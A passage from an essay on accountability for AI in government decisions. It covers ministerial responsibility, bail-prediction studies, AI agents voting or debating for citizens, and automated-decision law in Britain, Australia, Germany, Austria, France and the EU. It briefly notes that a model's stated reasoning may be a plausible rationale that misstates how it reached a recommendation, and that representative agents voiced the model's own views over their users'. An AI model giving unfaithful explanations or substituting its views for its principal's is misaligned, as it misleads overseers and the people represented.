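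He concedes that algorithms can catch tax evasion that an understaffed agency would miss, and that a carefully built one may be less prejudiced than officials, so refusing to use them has moral drawbacks too. His argument also counts against rule by human experts who can't explain their conclusions. He was writing before language models could discuss a decision with anyone in ordinary words. Their explanations address much of his worry if they accurately describe how the system reached its result. If they are more like the minister's speech about the ambulance, they make the problem worse, because people will think they understand the decision when they don't.

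### Ministers already answer for decisions they never saw

The minister could reply that no minister has ever met this standard. British ministers answer to Parliament for everything their departments do, but they know about very little of it. Margaret Hodge told the Constitution Committee that the Home Office had 28 civil servants when this convention took shape, and about 34,000 by 2012. She thought it was wrong to suppose that one minister could be accountable for them all. When junior tax officials lost a disc with confidential information on 25 million people, the minister had to account for the loss, though no minister had handled the disc.

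The convention deliberately covers actions that ministers didn't know about. In 1954 the agriculture minister, Sir Thomas Dugdale, resigned over his officials' handling of farmland at Crichel Down that the Air Ministry no longer needed. He had been personally involved, so the case is a less clear example than its reputation suggests. The home secretary then told the Commons that a minister need not defend an official who had behaved badly without his knowledge, but that the minister would still be responsible to Parliament for what had gone wrong, and only he could tell it what had happened. English law goes further and, under the Carltona rule, treats many officials' decisions as the minister's own.

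Officials also supply the reasons. They draft answers to parliamentary questions and brief ministers for hearings, so ministers routinely defend choices that someone else made, using arguments that someone else wrote. If a minister may do this for a civil servant she has never met, it is hard to see why she may not do it for software.

Some critics would say the human arrangement was never defensible either. The commentator David Allen Green calls it "responsibility without power". *Increasing Accountability*, a chapter on the British civil service, describes how the Thatcher government set up executive agencies partly because it seemed reasonable to hold officials rather than ministers accountable for administrative failures.

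The Constitution Committee heard these complaints and still wanted to keep the convention. If a minister could say that she had not decided something herself, Parliament would get no answer, and ministers would disown failures while taking credit for successes. That is also a good reason to make ministers answer for AI systems, but it does not limit how much they delegate to those systems. A minister could hand over every decision in her department and still satisfy the convention by appearing in Parliament to apologise. So the objection defeats the simplest version of the argument from public defence, because someone can answer for a decision that no person made.

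### What a chain of people adds

The reply is that the minister heads a chain of people whom she can question and have dismissed, and who can refuse. In Bovens's account, the minister takes the blame in public and then calls her senior officials to account in private. They do the same with the people below them, so every manager in the middle is both an actor, who must answer to someone, and a forum, to which others must answer.

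When the committee asks about the maternity unit, the minister can trace the decision to an official who compared the two towns and ask him why he preferred to close the unit on the coast. If he thought the ambulance figure was wrong, he could have objected before anyone approved the closure. He also knew that somebody might ask him about it one day, and Bovens notes that people who expect a bad verdict often change what they do in advance. The minister's answer to Parliament is second-hand, but it comes from someone who weighed the options and had something to lose by doing it badly.

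Real chains of accountability work less well than this. Durrant, writing for the Institute for Government, notes that Amber Rudd lost her job as home secretary over the Windrush scandal, in which the Home Office mistreated long-settled Caribbean migrants, although her officials had briefed her poorly. In 2020, after an algorithm for setting school exam grades in England failed, the education secretary stayed while the head of the exams regulator and the top education official left, as The New European complained at the time. In both cases the wrong people arguably bore the consequences, but they could be asked what they had known.

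Sometimes there is nobody to ask about a policy, because it passed through committees whose members followed old habits, added a few ideas and moved to other jobs before anyone saw the results. Bovens calls the outcome a mixture of "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". So the reply shows what would be lost in a department where the chain works, but not that human departments are always better than software at producing an answer.

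### Logs and stated reasoning

A defender of AI might say that good records could replace the chain of accountability and work better. Officials can forget, cover for a friend or retire. A log of what a system received and produced has none of these problems, and a language model can write out its reasoning at any length.

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) develops the legal side of this idea for American agencies. Each AI system would have a dossier recording its purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. If an update in effect changed the rule a system applied, the agency would have to go through a new public process. Courts would defer to agencies based on whether they had audited their systems properly, rather than on their expertise. Caputo also thinks better methods for examining AI may one day let courts check an agency's reasoning more closely than they ever could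 with human administrators.

He may be right. A well-kept AI system could be easier to examine than a person when the question is which considerations settled the outcome. Nobody can take the minister back to Tuesday night, tell her that the ambulance needs an hour and see whether she still closes the coastal unit. With a stored copy of the system, an auditor can run that test in minutes, and then another in which the site is worth nothing.

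The system's own explanation is less reliable evidence than such tests. Busuioc reviewed methods that use a simple model to explain a complicated one and found that they only approximate the original, sometimes using different variables. She wrote about systems that predict or classify rather than about language models, but the same doubt applies to a language model's stated reasoning, which may describe how the system reached its recommendation or may only be a plausible case for it. Busuioc would rather have public bodies use models simple enough to read directly. She cites a comparison in which models with two or three factors predicted reoffending as well as COMPAS, which used 137.

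Even perfect records would supply only part of what Bovens requires. Caputo separates being able to understand a decision from being able to identify who is responsible for it, and treats both as conditions for accountability, not as accountability itself. Someone still has to appear before the committee, accept that the site's value was given too much weight, and perhaps lose her post. Records can help her give a much better account of the decision, provided she reads them while she can still change it.

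Auditors could also help the coastal town without requiring every resident to read a dossier. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021) argues that a government can be accountable to the public indirectly, by opening its systems to auditors. Danaher would probably not be satisfied, because he thinks deferring to the few people who understand a system only replaces rule by algorithm with rule by experts. But auditors who report that the decision was based on the price of the land at least give the residents a reason they can dispute.

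### Why the judgment of staff matters

The argument from public defence applies to civil servants and caseworkers, whereas the argument from representation mostly doesn't, since nobody voted for them. Ministers can answer for decisions they never saw only if somebody below them exercised judgment. If AI replaces the official who compared the two towns, and then the manager who would have queried his figures, the minister is still liable, but she has only a log and a supplier's helpline to consult when she tries to find out what happened.

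Schmitz and Bryson accept that officials should mostly be predictable, but they draw on the political theorist Bernardo Zacka to argue that a public service also depends on its staff having different moral outlooks. One official is strict about rules and another worries about hard cases, so they correct each other, question instructions and occasionally blow the whistle. An AI model can refuse an instruction too, but its developer has shaped what it refuses, and it will tend to allow the same things in every office that uses it. Max Weber's classic account of bureaucracy, by contrast, suggests that replacing officials with machines would be no great loss, because his ideal official carries out an order as if he agreed with it, whatever he privately thinks, and a machine can do that without effort.

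Judgment can also move to people whom the minister can't easily question. A programmer at the supplier may have decided to include the site's value in the ranking, taking it for a routine entry under costs. Busuioc argues that designers in this position effectively make policy. Schmitz and Bryson insist that such losses of responsibility result from design choices and are not inevitable. The ministry could have required an official to approve the list of factors and record why each was included.

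The same applies on a smaller scale in a legislator's office. If a caseworker put the letter about the hospice bed at the bottom of the pile, the member can ask the caseworker why, apologise to the woman who wrote it, and make sure it doesn't happen again. If a model put it there and nobody checked, the member can still apologise but can't tell the woman why her letter went unread.

Where people are likely to demand reasons for a decision, someone in the chain of responsibility has to have weighed it while it was still possible to refuse. That person will often be a civil servant rather than the minister. Some tasks in a department don't need this, such as numbering the pages of a briefing, because nobody will ask the minister to defend how they were done.

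## The case for giving AI a larger share of public decisions

When a person has to weigh every decision, some may be made badly or too late to help, which usually harms the people waiting for them. Supporters of giving AI more public decisions say that this already happens because officials are overworked. They also say that AI judges some matters more accurately or consistently than officials do, and that its mistakes are easier to find and fix. Some add that AI agents could represent citizens more closely than a legislator can.

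### Judges and an algorithm on bail

After an arrest, a judge may have to decide whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg et al., 2018) compared judges with an algorithm on this decision and is still one of the best-documented comparisons of its kind. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, explains how the study dealt with two problems that spoil most such comparisons.

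Judges' predictions are hard to evaluate for two reasons. First, judges usually have several aims, so a decision that looks like a bad prediction may be a punishment. The judges in this study, however, could by law consider only whether a defendant might flee or be rearrested. Second, nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. But the courts assigned cases to judges at random, and some judges were more lenient than others. The lenient judges had released many people of the kind that strict judges jailed, so the researchers could see how those people behaved. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, the researchers tried a range of assumptions about what they would have done.

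In the simulations, the algorithm could have cut crime, measured mostly as failure to appear in court, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no more crime. It could do this while also reducing racial disparities. The judges had particular trouble with high-risk defendants, and released people with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as people with a 48% risk. They seemed to give too much weight to the current charge, so they often released high-risk defendants whose charge was minor. Even a model trained to imitate the judges did better than they did, presumably because it had learned their general approach without whatever distracted them in a particular case.

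Later work supports a narrower claim. Ashesh Rambachan reanalysed the same data in 2024 with weaker assumptions about what the judges wanted, and estimated that at least 20% of them made systematic mistakes in predicting risk. Outcomes clearly improved when the algorithm took over the decisions where those mistakes occurred. Whether it should take over all the decisions depended on the relative weight given to crime and jailing. In another setting, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

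Other algorithms have done worse than judges. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) used a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, to evaluate a tool that scores defendants on their age and criminal history. If the tool had decided alone, it would have misclassified more defendants than the judge did, mainly by requiring cash bail from people who would have caused no trouble. A language model also did worse than the judge. These systems were weaker than those now available, and the studies compared particular tools with particular judges, so they do not show how AI compares with people in general.

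Another argument is that AI can be more consistent than human officials. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite studies of asylum cases that found extreme differences between judges even though the courts had assigned the cases at random, so for some applicants the outcome depended heavily on which judge they got. A fixed scoring formula gives the same file the same score every time. A language model is less consistent, since its choice between two policies can change with the order in which it reads them, but a developer can test for this and average the answers, which nobody can do with a judge.

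### Mistakes that can be corrected once

*Assessing Automated Administration* (Coglianese and Lai, 2022) presents the defenders' case for automation in American public agencies, which is partly that fixing one algorithm may be easier than retraining thousands of officials. If a benefits agency finds that its software undercounts the earnings of seasonal workers, it can correct the software overnight and rerun the old cases. If 2,000 officials make the same mistake, the agency can send them a memo but can't be sure that they will all read it.

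People are also bad at explaining their own decisions. Judges say that they weigh many things when they set bail, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 1975 study in which judges seemed to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. In a later experiment, a simple rule that used only two factors best accounted for the decisions of about three-quarters of the participants. An inspector who asked these people for their reasons would have got sincere answers but learned little. But an auditor with a stored copy of an AI system can change one fact and see whether the outcome changes, as the maternity unit case showed.

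This argument is strong, but it depends on somebody inspecting the systems. Until someone notices it, a flaw in a national system harms far more people than one official's odd habit does. AI therefore has the advantage only where an agency tests the system and has the right to see how it works and the power to change it.

### Officials who are tired or late

Defenders of AI often complain that critics compare it with an ideal official. Coglianese and Lai argue that agencies should compare it with their current practice instead. If people wait for hours on the telephone to ask about a benefit, a chatbot that makes some mistakes may still serve them better. Coglianese and Lai also cite research suggesting that machine learning could help environmental inspectors find up to 600% more violators of water pollution rules by better targeting their factory visits. The inspectors would not be replaced,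 and they would make fewer wasted trips.

Supporters of giving AI a larger role also cite disasters, such as the launch of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, when managers who were tired and under pressure from one another approved a flight in cold weather and seven people died. They argue that bad human decisions are common enough to count against leaving things as they are, though they don't claim that AI would have prevented this disaster.

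The same argument applies to elected officials. Suppose the member with the assisted dying bill also has to vote on fifty amendments to a fisheries bill by Thursday, and none of her four staff knows anything about fisheries. If a rule forbids her to follow an AI model's recommendation, she will follow the whip or a colleague who once represented a port rather than weigh each amendment herself. A recommendation from a model that had read all fifty might well serve the fishing towns better than advice from either.

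Lack of time can justify giving officials more help from AI rather than delegating decisions to it. A legislator with one evening to review fifty amendments could have a model separate the six that matter from the forty-four that change little, then spend her time on the six. This works if she can trust the sorting, and it is probably the best answer for her. It works less well for an agency with 200,000 undecided claims, where even a short look at each would take years. The choice there may be between software deciding a claim this month and a person deciding it long after the claimant has lost her flat.

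### An agent for every citizen

The most ambitious proposal would bypass elected officials. Voters choose between parties that each offer a bundle of policies, though they may prefer one party on taxes and another on schools. Under "augmented democracy", proposed by the physicist César Hidalgo, each citizen would train a software agent to express their views on individual policies. Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues (2024), in *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, mention the possibility of an "election" for every decision, with AI agents casting the votes. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025) applies the idea to shareholder votes. If legislators should simply carry out their constituents' wishes, it is hard to see what they would add to such a system.

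*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) tested how well models can predict people's policy preferences. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, 267 volunteers made 8,719 choices between pairs of policies taken from the two main candidates' programmes. Gudiño-Rosero trained language models on the choices of half the volunteers, then had them predict the other half's choices from personal details such as age, education and political leaning. The best model was right about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. In most comparisons the models also beat a rule that assumed people always preferred their own candidate's policies, so they captured preferences that party labels alone do not predict.

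The models were small and are now old, and newer ones given each person's stated opinions would probably do better. But the older models were more accurate for left-wing and college-educated volunteers than for others. If that pattern persisted, the people politicians already hear least would get the least accurate agents.

Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *Habermolt*, put such agents on a live website. Each agent interviews its user, remembers the answers, and then joins debates while the user is away. It writes an opinion in the user's name and ranks proposed group statements, and the platform picks the winning statement. Opinions that agents wrote from memory resembled one another more than opinions based on a fresh interview about the topic. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same four words. Agents that knew more about their users did not write more distinctive opinions,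 which suggests that the opinions partly reflected the model's own view. Users could correct what an agent had said for them, but only 8 of 91 did.

People in another experiment were fairly happy with AI agents that spoke for them. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) asked 746 Americans to help divide a budget between AI safety priorities. They did this in three ways: speaking for themselves in a discussion with AI agents, sending an agent to speak for them, and telling a single AI system what they wanted. They rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10 for taking part themselves, 6.9 for sending an agent and 6.1 for the single system. They thought sending an agent was about as fair as speaking for themselves, though one participant felt that the agent had been "steamrolled".

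That complaint may have had some basis. In almost 6,000 simulated discussions, Anthis and colleagues found that agents had more influence on the final budget if their instructions told them to write at length or cooperate less. Agents built on Claude also had more influence, and those built on Mistral had less. Elections give each citizen one vote, but in a debate between agents, a citizen with a better model or a craftier prompt would have more say. But lobbyists and donors already make representation unequal, and software designers could at least limit how often an agent speaks.

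A deeper problem is that people change their minds when they take part. The volunteers' preferred budgets moved by an average of 15.4 percentage points over a discussion they joined themselves, and by 13.9 points when an agent went instead. Some of this movement may be noise, but an agent that accurately repeats what someone said in an earlier interview can still defend a position that person has dropped. As an alternative, *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) favors AI that helps citizens explain their views and understand each other's over AI that speaks for them.

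### "Machines cannot do it"

In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. No AI had won it before, AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026). Knowing how events are likely to turn out is a large part of what people mean by political experience, so the easiest reply to all these proposals, that politics takes experience no machine has, no longer works.

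AI does well at other political skills too. Low and colleagues describe a large British study from 2024 in which an AI mediator drafted statements for groups that disagreed, and people preferred its statements to those written by human mediators. Summerfield and colleagues cite a study in which messages by GPT-4, a model from 2023, were more persuasive than messages by experts such as political consultants, though in another study a different model did no better than ordinary people. They also report that the city council of Porto Alegre in Brazil passed a law written entirely by a language model as early as November 2023.

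"Machines cannot do it" is a poor reason to reserve a decision for humans. A rule based on that claim makes decisions worse for no reason if the claim is already false. Even if it is true now, it may stop being true with the next model, and anyone who gave no other reason will then have to hand the decision over.

### Competence and authority

Whether someone would make the best decision is a question of competence, which is separate from whether they have the authority to make it. People often have one without the other. The country's leading expert on maternity care may know far more than the health minister about which unit to close, and the minister would be foolish to ignore him, but he has no authority to close one. She does, and even if she chooses badly, her decision will stand unless a court or Parliament stops it.

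The defenders' first three arguments are about competence. If a decision was reserved for humans only because people did it better, these arguments remove the justification. Examples include forecasting a flood, estimating whether a defendant will turn up in court and, where the rule leaves no room for judgment, checking whether an applicant has paid enough contributions for a pension. If AI does these tasks better, keeping a person in charge of each one only means more mistakes, and in bail cases those mistakes put people in jail for no good reason. Someone must still be responsible for using the system and correcting errors, but no one needs to redo every calculation.

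The assisted dying vote and the decision to close the maternity unit stay reserved for humans however good the models become. Voters did not elect a model to cast that vote, even if anyone could establish that it had a better record of moral reasoning. If software decided on the closure, the coastal town would have nobody to question or remove, even if the software were more accurate.

Many decisions require both a factual estimate and a value judgment. A judge deciding bail has to estimate the risk of releasing the defendant and also decide how much risk justifies jail. AI may take over the estimate, but estimating risk more accurately does not entitle it to set that limit.

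Competence still matters to authority, however. A government that knowingly kept a much worse procedure because it preferred human officials would owe an explanation to the people it harmed. A legislature can also transfer authority by passing a law that lets software decide certain claims, just as it lets agencies make rules. Where the constitution allows this, the software's decisions would have a proper legal basis. According to the argument from authority, a system does not gain the right to decide merely because it decides better.

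Unlike the first three, the fourth argument is partly about authority. If a citizen's agent really spoke for her, it could claim some of the authority her representative now has. But she would have to give it that authority knowingly and be able to take it back, and most Habermolt users never corrected a single opinion.

### What counts as a better decision

Even the argument from competence depends on agreement about what makes a decision better. Kleinberg's algorithm could be used to reduce crime, to jail fewer people, or to do some of both, and the data cannot determine which to choose. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi make the same point about the level of risk at which a tool labels a defendant dangerous. Lowering that threshold means jailing more people who would offend, but also more who would not. Judges who are equally good at prediction may still disagree about where to set it.

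Fairness raises the same difficulty more sharply. Two standards sound reasonable. The first is that, among defendants a tool labels high-risk, the same share of each racial group goes on to reoffend. The second is that the tool wrongly labels the same share of people who don't reoffend in each group, and catches the same share of those who do. Except in highly unusual cases, no tool can meet both standards when the groups reoffend at different rates. Someone has to choose between them, and the people who lose by that choice may want to know who made it.

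People sometimes disagree about whether a difference between humans and machines is a fault. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) gave the language model GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Precedent strongly affected the model, while the judges were more easily swayed by legally irrelevant factors, such as how sympathetic the defendant seemed. According to a Washington Post article quoted in University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, this shows either the judges' fallibility or "their superior wisdom". More data on how judges and models behave would not settle which.

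Bail decisions are also unusually easy to evaluate. The defendant either comes to court or doesn't, and under the law, the judges had to consider little else. When the town council chooses between the bridge and the school roof, no later event will prove that it chose correctly. If the bridge stays up and the roof leaks, residents will disagree about whether that was a success. An AI system's record on bail or in a forecasting contest may show that it can estimate when the bridge will fail, but it doesn't establish whether the drivers or the pupils should come first.

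Coglianese and Lai accept a version of this limit. They write that machine learning needs a mathematically precise goal, and that "fairness" is too vague. Language models have loosened that requirement, since anyone can now tell one to be fair and get a fluent recommendation. But the instruction is still vague, and the model interprets it using whatever it learned about fairness in training.

A defender of AI could correctly answer that officials have no measurable target for such choices either, so nobody has shown that people make them better. If no test can show whether people or AI choose better, we have to decide who should choose on the basis of authority rather than competence.

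### Delegation with limits

The most careful proposals to delegate governance to AI treat these questions separately. In *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, Caputo (2025) considers the governance of AI itself, where the pressure to delegate is especially strong because AI systems may become too complex for their overseers to follow. He borrows from American administrative law, which has long dealt with agencies that know more than the Congress that created them and may depart from what Congress intended.

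Congress may delegate power to an agency only if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide its use, and it must be very explicit when delegating major questions. Agencies must take comments from the people affected and give the reasons they actually acted on, since courts reject justifications invented afterwards. Caputo would apply similar conditions to AI. An AI system might work out how a company should divide its limited staff and computing power between safety tests, with a person approving any large shift. It might also propose when a new model needs a full safety evaluation, though an accountable person might still have to accept or reject the proposal. For matters such as critical risk thresholds or autonomous weapons, he suggests people should design the rules themselves or closely direct the AI that does.

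The health minister could delegate in the same way. She might decide that no woman in labour should be more than 40 minutes from a maternity unit, that staffing must meet a certain standard, and that land values must not affect the choice. An AI system could then search thousands of arrangements and choose the cheapest that meets these conditions, probably better than her officials would. Setting the three conditions would take most of the judgment, and the minister would have done that herself. If the coastal unit closed because an ambulance could reach another unit in 35 minutes, residents could ask her why she had chosen a limit of 40.

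## What the law requires a person to decide

A minister who wanted software to plan maternity care would first need to know whether the law allowed it. Legislatures and courts have settled similar questions about tax debts, loans and votes, and their answers show which decisions the law requires a person to make. But most of these rules are older than language models, and their drafters were often worried about other dangers, such as party bosses giving orders to members of parliament.

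### Casting a vote

Under Article 38 of Germany's Basic Law, members of the Bundestag are "not bound by orders or instructions and responsible only to their conscience". This free mandate, as lawyers call it, protects them from other people's instructions, but they may still take an AI model's advice, or even follow it blindly. German members follow their party on most votes without breaking any law. Because the clause rules out binding promises, nobody could enforce a contract in which a candidate agreed to vote however a particular model recommended.

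Other constitutions regulate the act of voting. Article 79 of Spain's constitution makes members' votes personal and forbids members to delegate them. Article 27 of France's constitution also makes the vote personal, but a statute may permit proxies in exceptional cases, and no member may hold more than one. Under the US House's pandemic rules, a member could cast votes for up to ten absent colleagues and had to cast each one exactly as instructed. This is a poor precedent for an AI agent that chooses a side, because the proxies had no choice to make. It fits an agent that only enters a vote the member has already decided on better, except that a proxy had to be another member.

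In January 1987, France's Constitutional Council upheld a law after opponents complained that its supporters had cast more votes than there were supporters in the room. The Council held that such votes would void a law only if they recorded a member as voting against his own opinion and the law would have failed without them. By that reasoning, a law passed with votes that an AI agent entered would probably survive, as long as the agent voted as the members wanted.

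### Deciding in a minister's name

English law rarely requires a minister to decide in person. The Carltona rule, which lets officials decide on a minister's behalf, comes from *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), in which a company challenged the wartime requisition of its factory because an official had made the decision. In the Court of Appeal, Lord Greene rejected the challenge because ministers have too much to do to decide everything themselves, and they answer to Parliament for their officials. If a minister gave an important matter to someone too junior to handle it, Parliament could call the minister to account for that.

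It is uncertain whether the Carltona rule could cover software. A department with 200,000 undecided claims has the problem Lord Greene described, and a minister can answer for choosing a bad system much as she can for choosing a bad official. But the rule concerns officials who work under her authority, and software is not an official. Parliament has not relied on the rule for benefits, because the Social Security Act 1998 expressly allows an officer or "a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible" to make the secretary of state's decisions. Parliament would hardly have needed those words if Carltona already covered computers, though drafters sometimes spell things out to be safe.

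The *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) from Australia's federal drafting office, OPC, also requires express authority in legislation before a system makes an administrative decision, though the note is guidance and not official policy. Agencies should take legal advice before automating anything that involves judgment, such as whether someone is a fit and proper person to hold a licence. The legislation must also nominate a "natural person", usually the minister or a department head, who legally counts as having made the system's decision, although the list of possible nominees includes an agency, which is not a natural person. People can then question the nominee, but she had no reasons of her own for the decision. In July 2026 the government gave the attorney-general the job of developing a wider framework, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*.

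A few decisions do belong to the minister alone. In 1973 the British government interned Gerry Adams, later the leader of Sinn Féin, without trial in Northern Ireland, and courts then convicted him of trying to escape. The UK Supreme Court quashed the convictions in 2020 because a junior minister had considered the internment order, whereas the legislation required the secretary of state to consider it himself. Such a requirement would also rule out leaving the decision to an AI system.

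A minister who decides personally must also know enough about the matter. In a 2005 case about a ban on kava-kava, a herbal remedy, the Court of Appeal refused to treat a minister as knowing whatever his officials knew. His briefing could be short, but it had to include everything the law required him to consider. The challenge failed because the missing material was not important enough. The same reasoning should apply to an AI summary. If it left out a fact about the coastal unit that the minister had a legal duty to consider, a court could quash the closure even if she had read the whole summary.

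### A tax letter that was not a decision

Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about A$1.16 million, including about A$335,000 in interest. In November 2014 his accountant asked the office to waive the interest. A tax officer in Hobart spoke to both men and then entered some details into a template. The system produced and sent a letter that the officer had not read. The office agreed in the letter to accept A$839,115.43, "inclusive of" interest, by 30 January. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. In 2016 the office waived only a small part of the interest.

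Pintarich argued that the letter had already waived the interest and that the office could not decide again. Two of the three judges ruled against him in the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). They agreed that the natural reading of the letter was that the payment would settle the whole debt. But they held that a decision needs both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. The officer had reached no conclusion about the interest, partly because he wrongly believed that he had no authority to waive so much. There had therefore been no decision, and the office was free to make one in 2016. The High Court refused to hear a further appeal (The Tax Institute, 2018).

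Justice Kerr dissented. He would have asked whether the officer was following the office's normal practices and whether outsiders would take the result for a decision. The officer was doing his job and meant to send a letter. Kerr thought the office could not have disowned the letter if the officer had dictated it, got back a faulty version and signed that without checking. Kerr accepted that decisions usually involve a mental process, but thought this was "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past" because agencies already used computers to decide cases in bulk.

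The majority's test protected the government from a man who had relied on its letter, even though the test sounds like a defence of human judgment. Anyone who receives a favourable decision from a machine could lose it in the same way, unless a statute makes the machine's output count as a decision. The majority replied that such mix-ups were unlikely to happen often. Kerr doubted that in 2018, and there is more reason to doubt it with AI agents that write and send letters by themselves. His approach would hold an agency to more of its clerical errors, but the law can provide ways to correct them.

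The case also does not settle how much thought a decision requires. The minister who approved the closure of the coastal unit after reading one line reached a conclusion and expressed it, so she would probably satisfy the two-part test. The trial judge's description was more demanding. He expected the officer to turn his attention to the application and the reasons for it, and the minister did nothing like that.

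### Discretion in Germany and Austria

Under section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act (*Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*), an authority may issue a decision fully automatically only if a legal provision allows it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. An official has discretion when the facts are clear but the law leaves open what to do about them, for example whether to make someone demolish an illegal shed. An authority has a margin of assessment when the law uses a vague term, such as a candidate's "suitability" for a post, and courts mostly let the authority decide whether the term applies.

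Broadcasting fees are a typical use. Section 10a of the states' broadcasting-fee treaty lets broadcasters issue fee notices automatically under the same two limits. Most German states copied section 35a, according to Guckelberger's *Algorithmenbasierte Verwaltungsentscheidungen* (2024). But tax and social security law are looser and allow full automation whenever an official has no reason to look at the individual case.

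Section 35a reserves judgment for people, however well software might do it, so the rule concerns who has the authority to decide. It is also blunt, because it doesn't depend on how serious the decision is. Permission for a street party may need an official because it involves discretion, while a ruinous tax bill that leaves no room for choice may not.

On 2 December 2026, Bavaria's parliament voted to drop the limit on automated decisions. Until now, discretionary decisions there have always needed an official, Antenne Bayern's *Was darf KI?* reports. The key sentence in the bill, as the Bayerischer Landtag printed it, lets an authority issue a decision entirely automatically and sets no conditions for doing so. Florian Herrmann, the minister responsible, suggested starting with subsidies, public contracts, admissions to markets and simple building permits, according to the Bayerische Staatszeitung.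 Johannes Becher, a Green member, called the law a blank cheque for AI.

Herrmann had argued in the summer that people's discretionary decisions are often estimates of probability anyway, such as whether a child is in danger at home. БНТ's *Алгоритми вместо социални работници*, a Bulgarian version of a Bavarian broadcaster's report, quotes two people who disagree with him. Mario Martini, a law professor, says the law also requires officials to make value judgments and balance competing interests. Detlef Rüsch, a social worker, recalls visiting a family with a colleague. He wanted to remove the child, but she thought the bond with the parents should count for more. The child stayed, and he now thinks she was right. As with bail, a better estimate of the danger would not have settled how much the bond should count.

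The federal government may loosen its own rule too. A draft from the interior ministry would let each authority decide whether to automate, without a special legal provision. Presse Augsburg's *BMI plant Genehmigungsfiktion nach drei Monaten* reports that the exceptions include complex balancing decisions, cases that seriously affect fundamental rights, and cases where applicants give good reasons for a closer look. In early December the draft had not yet gone to cabinet, according to *Bürokratieabbau*, a report on the government's plans to cut bureaucracy.

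Austria used to be stricter than Germany. A person had to approve every written decision, and Parlament Österreich's explanatory notes treat this approval as an official's act of will in each case, much like the mental process in Pintarich. On 23 September 2026 the lower house voted to allow fully automatic decisions, whether by fixed rules or by AI. The upper house still had to consent, which *Österreich erlaubt Bescheide ohne Menschen* (Cornelißen, 2026) called a formality. According to APA-OTS's *Nationalrat schafft rechtliche Grundlagen für KI in Verwaltungsverfahren* (2026), the same law lets authorities pay some benefits before anyone applies.

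Heute's *KI statt Beamte* reports that the Austrian law extends to discretionary decisions and that automatic decisions will no longer carry the name of a responsible person. The government says it will automate only large batches of similar cases, such as grant applications, in fields that it lists in advance. According to APA-OTS's *KI in der Verwaltung* (2026), the authority must test and monitor the system, be able to step in at any time, and label the decisions as automatic. Anyone who receives an automatic decision has two weeks to object, with or without reasons. If they object, the decision lapses and the authority has to decide again.

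According to Abendzeitung's *Richter KI*, most people in Bavaria could only challenge a decision by suing, and lawyers in the governing CSU party have proposed letting them ask for a human review first. Objecting to a decision, as people can in Austria, is cheaper and quicker than suing, but it only helps people who realise something is wrong. It also gets them a new decision, but not necessarily anyone to question about the old one. Australia's nominated official does more to give people someone to question.

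### Rules that people set in advance

French law allows an authority to decide an individual's case solely by algorithm, under conditions that the Constitutional Council examined in June 2018. Opponents complained that officials would be giving up their power to assess each case. The Council upheld the law because people would still set the rules and criteria in advance. It added that the authority must be able to explain to the person concerned, in detail and in a form she can understand, how the system handled her case. An authority therefore can't rely solely on an algorithm that may revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval.

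A language model usually doesn't change while an agency is using it, so it may not count as revising its own rules. But nobody wrote down the rules it applies, and an authority would struggle to explain them in detail. A minister who sets the conditions for maternity care herself and uses software only for the search is much closer to what the Council had in mind.

### Decisions about a person

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The article allows exceptions for contracts, explicit consent, and laws that authorise the decision and include safeguards.

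Because the rule covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, an organization could try to avoid it by having a person approve whatever the machine produces. The EU's Court of Justice limited this option in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score for her from SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and the bank made the decisions. The court held that the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency could avoid the rule because it made no loans, and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated.

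American courts have also considered how much weight a score carried. According to Coglianese and Lai, Wisconsin's supreme court let a judge use a risk score in sentencing in *State v. Loomis* (2016) because it was not the "determinative factor". They conclude that US law contains no intrinsic barrier to automated decisions by public agencies, even if nobody checks each one. Caputo counts more than 3,600 reported uses of AI in federal agencies, 445 of them "high-impact". He reads the Supreme Court's recent rulings as an effort to clarify who is responsible for government action. An agency could meet that aim without having a person decide every case.

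Britain has moved away from the EU's rule. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 generally permits significant automated decisions, as long as the organisation informs the person and lets her comment, contest the decision and get a human to intervene. It keeps tighter limits on decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records. The Act counts a decision as solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement". Routinely clicking to approve should therefore not count as meaningful involvement, but it is hard to prove how much thought a person gave to a decision before approving it.

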